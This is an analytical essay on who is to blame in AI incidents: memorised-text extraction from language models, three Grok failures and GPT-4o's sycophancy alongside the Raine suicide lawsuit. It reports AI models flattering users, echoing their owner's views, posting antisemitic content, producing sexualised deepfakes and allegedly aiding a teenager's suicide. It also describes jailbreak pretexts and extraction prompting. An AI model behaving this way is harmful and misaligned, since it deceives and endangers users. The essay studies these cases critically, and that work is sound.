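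Experts also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert wrote prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. He then took 19 articles, one from each news outlet, and tried to force the models to reproduce the text with more than 9,400 prompts, about 500 per article. He recovered an average of 2.3% of each article.

The publishers' experts tried much harder. By OpenAI's account, they used over 250 million prompts, some on unreleased models or with settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot reach. They extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the targeted works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. In a 1,000-word article, 4.4% is a sentence or two. But the publishers claim 10.8 million works in total, so 2.6% could mean as many as 280,000 articles with some memorised text. The long passages in Exhibit J are clearly exceptional,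 which is to be expected because lawyers picked them for a complaint.

Anyone can download open-weight models, so researchers can test them without a company's filter in the way. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments measuring how much of 200 books 14 such models had memorised. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but an average across many texts can hide exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that prompting it with the opening words was enough to extract nearly the whole book.

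| What people tested | Kind of prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million ChatGPT conversations | Users' own | 24 verbatim copies of news text |
| 710 news articles | Questions and requests about the articles | No copies in 68,000 answers |
| Lyrics by nine German authors | Simple requests | Large parts verbatim |
| 19 news articles | Written to extract text | 2.3% of an article on average |
| Millions of news articles | Written to extract text, with special access | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles |
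| 200 books in 14 open-weight models | Written to extract text | Little from most books, nearly all of at least one |

ChatGPT reproduced the German lyrics when asked for them, so copying wasn't limited to contrived prompts. One likely reason is that many websites carry the words of a famous song, while most of the Times's articles are decades old and probably appear in few places. No one could have told from a low rate of copying across all conversations that ChatGPT could recite these songs on request.

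### When a prompt creates the copy

If a user pastes in an article and asks for it back, the result shows only that the software can repeat text. So it makes sense to check how much of the output was already in the prompt. Tay's dictated posts came entirely from the prompts. In the Apple example, the prompt contained the lead-up but not the end of the sentence or the staff figures. OpenAI is right that the tester fed in parts of the articles, but that doesn't explain how GPT-4 produced the parts the tester left out.

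This test should exclude text from the prompt, as well as quotations and stock phrases that a model might know from elsewhere. The publishers follow a similar rule when they match their articles to OpenAI's training data. For Times articles, they remove quoted material and then require, among other things, a shared run of at least 16 words.

A tester can also get a closer match without supplying any words, by running a prompt many times and keeping the best result. If OpenAI's figure of tens of thousands of attempts is correct, the one hundred examples took an average of a few hundred attempts each. By the earlier arithmetic, a model that needs a few hundred attempts to produce a particular 50-word passage gives each correct word a probability of roughly 90%, which it could hardly do for an article that wasn't in its training data. The need for repeated attempts suggests that GPT-4's recall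 is unreliable, and perhaps limited to a few articles, but not that the tester supplied the text. Running the same prompts on a model trained without the article would directly measure the difference that training on it makes.

OpenAI puts more weight on a second test, how often ordinary use gives the same result. Its evidence here is good. A low rate in ordinary use shows that few people run into the defect, which matters a great deal for how much harm it does. But a model that copied nothing when someone asked about an article may still have memorised a passage that a determined tester can extract. OpenAI pointed out in its 2024 letter that the Times had used Exhibit J to argue that people would read its articles through ChatGPT without paying. The exhibit is weak evidence for that claim, since people are unlikely to cancel a newspaper subscription because a chatbot can recite 43 words.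 The conversation logs are much better evidence.

Ordinary use can change, however, as it did when people learned about Tay's repeat command. Extraction on the scale of the publishers' tests is unlikely to spread that way, because it took millions of prompts and special access. A short prompt that extracted text from popular articles could spread much faster.

The Times's prompting was an attack, as is every jailbreak the AI Security Institute attempts in its tests, but people do not usually blame the institute for the weaknesses it finds. In the examples that resemble the Apple article, the prompt revealed a defect that training had already caused. OpenAI has the stronger argument about how often readers encounter that defect.

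The right repair depends on which of these problems one wants to solve. Enforcing the terms of use against people who write extraction prompts would leave the memorised passages in the model. A filter can keep those passages from reaching users, and removing duplicate texts before training should reduce how many the next model memorises. A filter alone would not satisfy the Munich court, which counts a memorised lyric in the model's weights as a copy even if no user ever sees it.

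## Grok, 2025 to 2026: three incidents and three explanations

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag @Grok, and it replies in public. In May 2025, Grok brought up a conspiracy theory about South Africa when people asked it about baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. That July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed outdated code. The following winter, Grok made sexualised images of real people, and xAI and X said that responsibility lay mainly with the users who had asked for them.

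### An unauthorised instruction

For a few hours on 14 May, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", the false claim that somebody is trying to exterminate white South Africans. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics. The next evening xAI announced that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on the 14th. According to the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

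The evidence fits this explanation well. The users had asked innocent questions, so this was not a user attack. SpaceDaily reports that Grok also told one user it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is usually poor evidence, because the model can write a plausible answer without having the facts. This account deserves a little more weight because Grok had access to its system prompt, but it probably had no information about whether anyone at xAI had approved the instruction.

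xAI gave the time of the change but not its wording or its author. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had previously accused the country's leaders of pushing for such a genocide, so the missing name attracted attention. Nothing in the statement shows who wrote the instruction.

Whether the instruction was "unauthorised" affects who deserves blame inside the company, but it does little to explain why Grok misbehaved, because an approved instruction with the same wording would have had the same effect. Ezell and colleagues list the incident as a case of a system prompt that inadvertently encouraged bad behaviour. That seems half right, because somebody evidently wanted Grok to give a particular answer about South Africa, but presumably not in unrelated conversations, such as a reply to a baseball podcast. The model also contributed by failing to limit the instruction to conversations where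 it was relevant.

xAI reversed the change, which is the repair one would expect if the instruction was the cause. Its other repairs suggest a second cause, in supervision. The company said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and it promised checks to stop employees from altering the prompt in this way. It also promised a monitoring team on duty around the clock and began to publish Grok's system prompts. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok disregarded sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After one such change, a company can reasonably call the next one a failure of its own controls.

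### Old instructions in new code

xAI had published Grok's prompt, so outsiders could follow part of the next failure. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the holiday weekend of 4 July, the company added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused Grok's replies in the evening.

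Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which left it open to manipulation. He was blaming both users and the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, so his explanation is incomplete.

On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a third explanation, much more detailed than the first two. It said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had changed a "code path upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares the text the model receives. The update brought back an older set of instructions, which were active for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

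xAI then named the lines in Grok's instructions that it held responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which in a hateful thread meant writing a hateful reply. A third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said it had isolated these lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad behaviour stops.

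Ablation is much better evidence than Microsoft offered about Tay, because it tests a suspected cause directly. But xAI did not publish the replies it got with and without each line, so outsiders had to take the result on trust. Even if xAI did everything properly, changing only the instructions while keeping the same model can show that the instructions mattered, but not that the model didn't.

None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Grok could have followed them by being blunt and engaging about something else, so it must have supplied that material itself or continued it from users' posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was unsurprised, since developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. He thought the changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. On that account, the content came from training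 and the instructions triggered it. Czopek also concludes that training probably played a part. Researchers could test this by giving the same instructions to a different model. If that model stayed civil, xAI's claim about its own model would look doubtful.

The repairs do not settle what caused the bad posts, partly because xAI made two. It removed the published line about political incorrectness on Tuesday and the old code afterwards. The published line is similar but not identical to the one xAI later blamed, and the company's explanation does not list it as a cause. An outsider who saw the bad posts stop could not tell which removal had stopped them.

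Developers can also fix a fault in a different layer from the one that caused it. A week after the antisemitic posts, xAI admitted that its new model, Grok 4, tended to search for Musk's opinions when asked for its own. The model inferred that its views should match its maker's, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Nobody reported an instruction to search for Musk's opinions, which suggests a tendency in the model, yet xAI corrected it by rewriting the system prompt. Engineers can change a prompt in minutes, while retraining a model takes far longer, so they will often change the prompt whatever the cause.

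### The image editor

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under the country's privacy law for businesses, gives the fullest public account of how the failure that began in December 2025 came about. The failure involved no rogue employee or forgotten code.

xAI let the @Grok account generate images in March 2025 and edit existing ones about a month later. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving a person's face when it altered a photograph. Then, on 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures throughout X, including other people's. Within days, users were having Grok undress women and children in ordinary photographs and put them in sexual poses.

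The commissioner links the surge to the button, and the timing supports that. But the button sent users to Grok's own website, while most complaints were about images that people obtained by tagging @Grok on X, which had been possible since the spring. The button may have mattered mainly because it advertised what Grok could do, and once a few such images were public, anyone who saw them could copy the request. If so, a release without the button might have led to the same problem later.

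On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology that admitted "a failure in safeguards". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explains that Grok wrote it because a user asked for one. The apology is therefore neither an official admission nor evidence of what went wrong. xAI itself made no statement for days.

### How many images

Reporters and researchers counted different things:

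| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Public requests to put people in bikinis, during ten minutes on 2 January | 102 attempts |
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 images from @Grok, 25 December to 1 January | Around half showed people in minimal attire |
| AI Forensics | Sampled images, 13 and 14 January | Below 10% in minimal attire |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Estimated sexualised images, 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million, including 23,000 of children |
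| X | Posts removed after reports from Canadian users, up to 6 March | 126 |

DW repeats the Reuters count, which covers one short period and includes attempts that may have failed. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) has a clearer method because it classified images that Grok actually produced. But its "minimal attire" category is broad enough to include a picture that a user made of herself in a swimsuit. AI Forensics also judged that 2% of its first sample showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

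The figure of 3 million is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. Other press estimates put the total at 1.8 million for nearly the same period. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) labels all 3 million non-consensual, although nobody could establish that by looking at the images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents an estimate as a minimum and applies a legal category to images counted only as sexualised.

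X's count of 126 posts doesn't refute the larger figures, since it covers one country and includes only posts that users reported. xAI could have provided better numbers for its own website and app, but told the commissioner it had no reliable way to count. The commissioner took no position on the total. The companies did not deny that such images existed, and even the lower estimate is far too high for a few people to have made them all.

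### The case against the users

X first responded officially on 3 January. It promised to suspend offending accounts and work with the police, and warned that anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) notes that X did not apologize in the statement for what Grok could do. Musk posted the same warning that day, according to Futurism (2026).

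On 14 January Musk wrote that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and refuses anything illegal, although hostile hacks might produce something unexpected. He also said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors that Grok had made. ForkLog, which quotes the post, also reports that analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 allegedly made with Grok. Musk's denial covered only naked images, while most of the complaints were about sexualised images more broadly.

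xAI and X argued to the Canadian commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. They said "adversarial users" had deliberately bypassed the safeguards with innocent-looking words. They also said they had filters, human moderation and rules against sexualising children, and had never intended Grok to make such pictures.

Much of this is persuasive. Every image began when someone chose a photograph and asked Grok to alter it. A man who uses software to undress a classmate in a photograph knows what he is doing, and a better filter would not make him less guilty. If he also disguises his request to avoid that filter, he is attacking the system as well as misusing it. It is reasonable to prosecute such people, and useful for a company to help the police find them.

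But the comparison with uploading breaks down because someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, whereas Grok made the picture at the user's request. When the request came through a public thread, the @Grok account, which xAI operates, also posted the result there.

It is also unclear how many of the users were adversarial in the companies' sense. Neither company told the commissioner what share of the images came from people who had evaded a filter rather than simply asked. The requests that Reuters counted were for bikinis, which does not suggest that users were disguising what they wanted. If most simply asked, they misused a working function and had little security to defeat. Even if most did disguise their requests, the filter was weak if it failed so often on ordinary words.

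The commissioner replied to the companies that xAI and X had built the tool, run it as a business and released it without properly assessing the risk. This reply does not excuse the users. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada examined the companies' own privacy assessments. In its assessment, xAI had foreseen that people might use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation, but rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given its safeguards. One safeguard was to limit how much people could do without logging in, so that xAI could trace and ban bad actors.

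Banning users is sensible when there are only a few offenders, but it does not work when thousands of people make the same request in a week, because each ban comes after the picture is made. xAI had not considered requests on that scale. It had also not assessed @Grok separately, reasoning that the account was just another way to reach existing features. The commissioner disagreed because @Grok's pictures are public by default. X had assessed the earlier image model but did not assess Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after its release.

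So users can be guilty and companies can also be careless. Samra, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, concludes that a developer may remain accountable for harmful misuse it could have foreseen. Vergnolle goes further and argues that Grok's safeguards were missing because the company preferred speed and edginess. She cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Such a small team is evidence that safety was a low priority, but it does not prove that anyone decided to do without limits.

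### What the restrictions revealed

xAI and X say they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January xAI blocked @Grok from answering prompts for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and restricted the account's image generation to paying subscribers. It applied the block to Grok's website, its app and the version of Grok inside X on 14 January. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports X's public announcement a day later, which promised to stop images of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal".

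These repairs fit the critics' explanation better than the companies'. If a limited group of attackers had caused the problem, suspending their accounts might have been enough. X did suspend accounts, but xAI also changed what Grok would do for all users. The proportion of @Grok images showing people in minimal attire then fell from around half to below 10%. The subscription rule could have reduced the number of images without changing the proportion much, so the block probably caused most of the drop, unless free users had made far more of these requests than subscribers.

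xAI achieved this within about two weeks of learning of the problem, and nobody reported that it had to train a new image model first. It could presumably have installed much the same block before Christmas. That is good evidence that the release was unsound, although it is easier to design a filter after seeing what people ask for.

The block was also incomplete. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than @Grok did on X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters tested Grok after the restrictions and still obtained sexualised images, even when its reporters said that the people in them had not consented. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that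 found explicit material still on the platform.

Those failures suggest that the model could still make the images and that xAI was trying to contain this ability from outside the model. It is hard to call the ability itself a defect, because keeping a face recognisable while changing the clothes is also useful for harmless edits. Vergnolle mentions a lawsuit that accuses xAI of training Grok on images of child abuse. The accusation is so far unproven, but if it were true, part of the cause would lie in the training data.

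X told the Canadian commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give a baseline. Its revised privacy assessment cited the incident as evidence that its response protocol worked. The commissioner was not persuaded, because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical limits while Grok made possibly millions of images.

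### The regulators

Canada reached a conclusion first, when its privacy commissioner found on 11 June 2026 that xAI and X had broken the privacy law by using people's personal information without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The companies had argued that users, not the companies, collected and used the information in photographs, and did so for "personal" or "artistic" ends. The commissioner replied that the companies collected it themselves through a commercial service. The commissioner added that checking the consent of everyone in a photograph might well be impractical, but that the companies had created this difficulty in how they designed and released the tool.

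The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused. They disputed the findings and said they had already tightened the filters and restricted free users further. But they agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly statistical reports, which may supply the figures they failed to give in March. According to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), the commissioner cannot force them to comply. In a news release, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for powers to issue orders and fines.

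Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) opened on 12 January and was still under way in the autumn. Ofcom decided in February that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so it is investigating only X, the company that runs the social network. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers planned to test Grok on X from their own accounts.

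On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and the related complaints procedures. It had found that some users could reach pornography on X without age checks. X promptly corrected this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not found that X broke the law. If it provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before the decision becomes final.

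The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle reports that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough connected to it. The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026. A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week.

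## OpenAI's GPT-4o: a training fault in one statement, user misuse in another

In May 2025 OpenAI explained at length how its training had made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users. In November it told a California court that, to the extent that anything had caused the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used GPT-4o, his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it. The two statements concern different versions of the model, because Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update. But much of what OpenAI wrote in May is still relevant to its argument in November.

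### The update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April that made this habit much worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

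OpenAI published two post-mortems, which are engineers' reports on why a failure happened and how to prevent a repeat. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, called it "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

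According to the second post-mortem, OpenAI trains the model by having it write answers, scoring them with a set of reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, among other things, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

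An invented example shows how such an addition can go wrong. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, and training will push the model towards flattery even though the candid answer still scores higher on the main signal.

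The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including user ratings, fresher data and a different use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

The company called this an "early assessment". It did not report retraining the model without each change in turn, the equivalent of the ablation that xAI says it ran on Grok's instructions. The rollback is firmer evidence about the update as a whole, but it does not show how much the thumbs-up button contributed.

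### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. That result should have offered little reassurance, because a test that measures users' approval will tend to favour a model that has learned to win it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and researchers were studying emotional reliance. The company launched the model because its quantitative results were good, despite the testers' unease, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

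So OpenAI admits in the post-mortem that both a model defect and a deployment decision contributed to the failure. It also describes a gap in its safety testing, because the tests that could stop a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but checked the model's general behaviour less formally. It promised to treat personality faults as grounds for blocking future launches and to add tests for sycophancy. It wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice".

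### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, and later expanded their claims. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a boy who began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and soon confided in it about anxiety and thoughts of suicide. It quotes conversations in which ChatGPT gave him information about methods, advised him against opening up to his mother and offered to help him write a farewell letter. These are allegations, and the family's lawyers selected the quotations.

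The parents argue that the product worked as OpenAI designed it. ChatGPT remembered personal details by default, spoke like a sympathetic person, agreed with what Adam told it and kept inviting him to continue the conversation. They say OpenAI chose these features to make people depend on the product.

They also blame changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced them with instructions to let distressed users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved self-harm from the list of forbidden content to a section on taking extra care.

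The Raines read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording is narrower. A flat refusal may also be a poor response to someone in crisis. The clinicians whose open letter the Raines cite wanted ChatGPT to point out that it is not human and refer the person to someone who can help. Even under the February version, the model must not "encourage or enable self-harm". If ChatGPT wrote what the complaint quotes, it broke that rule, which suggests a failure to train the model to follow it as much as a fault in its wording. The Raines answer that the instructions contradicted one another, because OpenAI told the model to avoid harm and also never to leave the conversation.

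According to the family, Adam's use rose after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. The timing fits their explanation, but Adam might have written more anyway because his condition was getting worse.

### The launch and the long conversations

The Raines allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Some of these allegations rest on press reports and employees' remarks. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later case, repeats them but does not make them better established.

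Another month of testing might have found nothing if the testers had asked only single questions. The *First Amended Complaint* cites figures that OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next major model, GPT-5. In the category for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had scored 100% on tests that asked one question at a time, but 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The admission was about ChatGPT in general, not Adam's chats. The family cites it as evidence that OpenAI knew of a defect, but also calls it a distraction because, in their account, ChatGPT sometimes gave no warning even in a first exchange.

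The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company never ended a conversation. If so, OpenAI had the information it needed to act. But the software gave the last image he sent a risk score of zero, so part of the failure was in detection.

When OpenAI wrote in its first post-mortem that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", it was describing the late April update, released after Adam's death. The Raines' complaint wrongly cites the quotation as an admission about the model he used. OpenAI's remark that it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" would support the family's case better, since it suggests that the worry predated the update. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer has also called the model "insufficiently aligned", but this was not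 a company statement.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, denying the claims generally and raising several defences. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists these as lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the main passage, in which OpenAI wrote that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed", Adam's misuse had caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". OpenAI also called his use unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable and improper.

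OpenAI cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. PC Gamer quotes a rule against using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", and *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes another against bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI also pointed out that its help pages warn people to check ChatGPT's answers before relying on them.

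MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also said that he had told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that GPT-4o had passed mental health tests before its release.

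The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

The two sides contradict each other less than their tone suggests:

| Subject | What the family alleges | What OpenAI has said |
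|---|---|---|
| Referrals to help | ChatGPT sometimes offered them, then carried on | It made more than 100 |
| Testing before release | OpenAI cut it to a week | GPT-4o passed its mental health tests |
| Long conversations | OpenAI knew that its safeguards failed in them | Safeguards can become less reliable in them |
| Getting past safeguards | ChatGPT suggested the pretext itself | Adam broke a rule against bypassing them |
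| Earlier suicidal thoughts | Adam told ChatGPT about them | They predated his use of ChatGPT |

A model could pass short tests and still fail in a long conversation. It could also recommend a helpline 100 times and undo the benefit in the next message. The full transcripts would show how often that happened. Hyperdimensional's commentary *For All Issues So Triable*, published before OpenAI replied, remarked that the complaint hardly mentions the model's attempts to steer Adam towards help.

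OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal and accused the Raine family of quoting from them selectively. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) records in a December update that the family chose to keep only part of them sealed. This at least suggests the Raines were not relying on secrecy.

### A post-mortem and a pleading

OpenAI had a practical reason to get the cause of the flattery right, because the purpose of an engineering post-mortem is to fix the problem. If it had blamed users, it would have left the reward signals alone and probably produced another flattering model. It also had commercial reasons to be open, since it had already withdrawn the update and wanted customers to trust the next one.

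A pleading, the formal statement of a party's case, has a different purpose. In California, a defendant who does not deny an allegation is generally treated as admitting it, and one who leaves out a defence may lose the right to use it later. Lawyers therefore plead alternatives that would sound odd together in conversation, such as that ChatGPT caused no harm and that, if it did, Adam was also at fault. OpenAI made part of this point when it wrote that, as a defendant, it had to respond to the family's allegations.

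That explains why misuse appears in the answer, but it explains less well why OpenAI relied so heavily on its terms of use, which was a choice about how to argue the defence. The post-mortem was also an incomplete admission. It concerned a fault that OpenAI had already corrected, and the company named nobody the update had hurt.

The post-mortem is better evidence than OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit about what causes flattery in GPT-4o. The answer mainly shows which arguments OpenAI wants to keep available, though it also makes factual claims, such as the number of referrals, that anyone with the transcripts can check. However, the Raines quoted the first post-mortem against OpenAI within months, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to publish less next time.

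### Foreseeable misuse

Under product liability law, a manufacturer cannot assume that customers will follow the instructions. A chair manufacturer, for example, has to expect people to stand on its chairs to change light bulbs, even if a label warns against it. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and if it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the compensation, because a jury may divide the fault between the parties.

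These rules apply to products, so the Raines also have to show that ChatGPT is one. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they call it a defective product that was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They have some encouragement from Megan Garcia's earlier suit over her child's death against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, because the judge let most of her claims proceed. Futurism notes that this branch of the law would not have covered a service.

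The age violation is the least surprising of the breaches that OpenAI alleges. Teenagers use ChatGPT for homework, and the Raines say that OpenAI did not verify ages and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16. If OpenAI did little to enforce its age rule, the rule is weak evidence that the company could not have expected people to break it.

A person in crisis may break the ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm by talking about the crisis, so the people most likely to violate the rule are those who most need protection. OpenAI clearly expected such conversations, because its Model Spec included instructions for conducting them. In a September 2025 interview that the Raines quote, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week who die by suicide had probably talked to ChatGPT about it first. His estimate does not show that ChatGPT contributed to any of those deaths, but it makes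 it hard to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable.

OpenAI's best argument is that Adam got around the safeguards. The complaint itself shows him telling ChatGPT, after it resisted a question, that he was working on a fictional character. That fits the definition of a jailbreak, and Hyperdimensional concludes that he used such pretexts routinely. OpenAI can reasonably say that it expected distressed users but did not intend to help someone who hid why he was asking.

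Two facts in the complaint weaken this argument. ChatGPT had offered to help with questions for fiction before Adam gave that reason, so he was taking up its suggestion. And several of the worst replies that the Raines quote did not depend on a pretext, including its advice against confiding in his mother and its statement in their last conversation that it knew what he was asking. A court with the full transcripts could check whether a false explanation was still in effect at each harmful reply, because the bypass can account only for the replies that relied on it.

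On the evidence in the complaint, the breach of terms looks more like part of ordinary use than an independent cause. OpenAI's later changes suggest the same. After the suit, it introduced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says OpenAI was also developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. A company is unlikely to build these for a use it could not have foreseen, although making a product safer afterwards does not prove that it was defective before.

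Whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death is a separate and harder question. Researchers could investigate why it wrote what it did by giving the same conversations to other versions of the model, or to the same version with other instructions, but they can't observe what Adam would have done if the replies had been different. He said in the chats that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which makes it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. But a product can make an existing danger worse, and under California law a defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm to count as a cause, but need not be the only one.

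### The cases up to December 2026

More families and users sued in November 2025. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes the suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, whose parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from other people and encouraged his suicide during a four-hour conversation. Like the Raines, they blame a defective design, but they also accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding a suicide.

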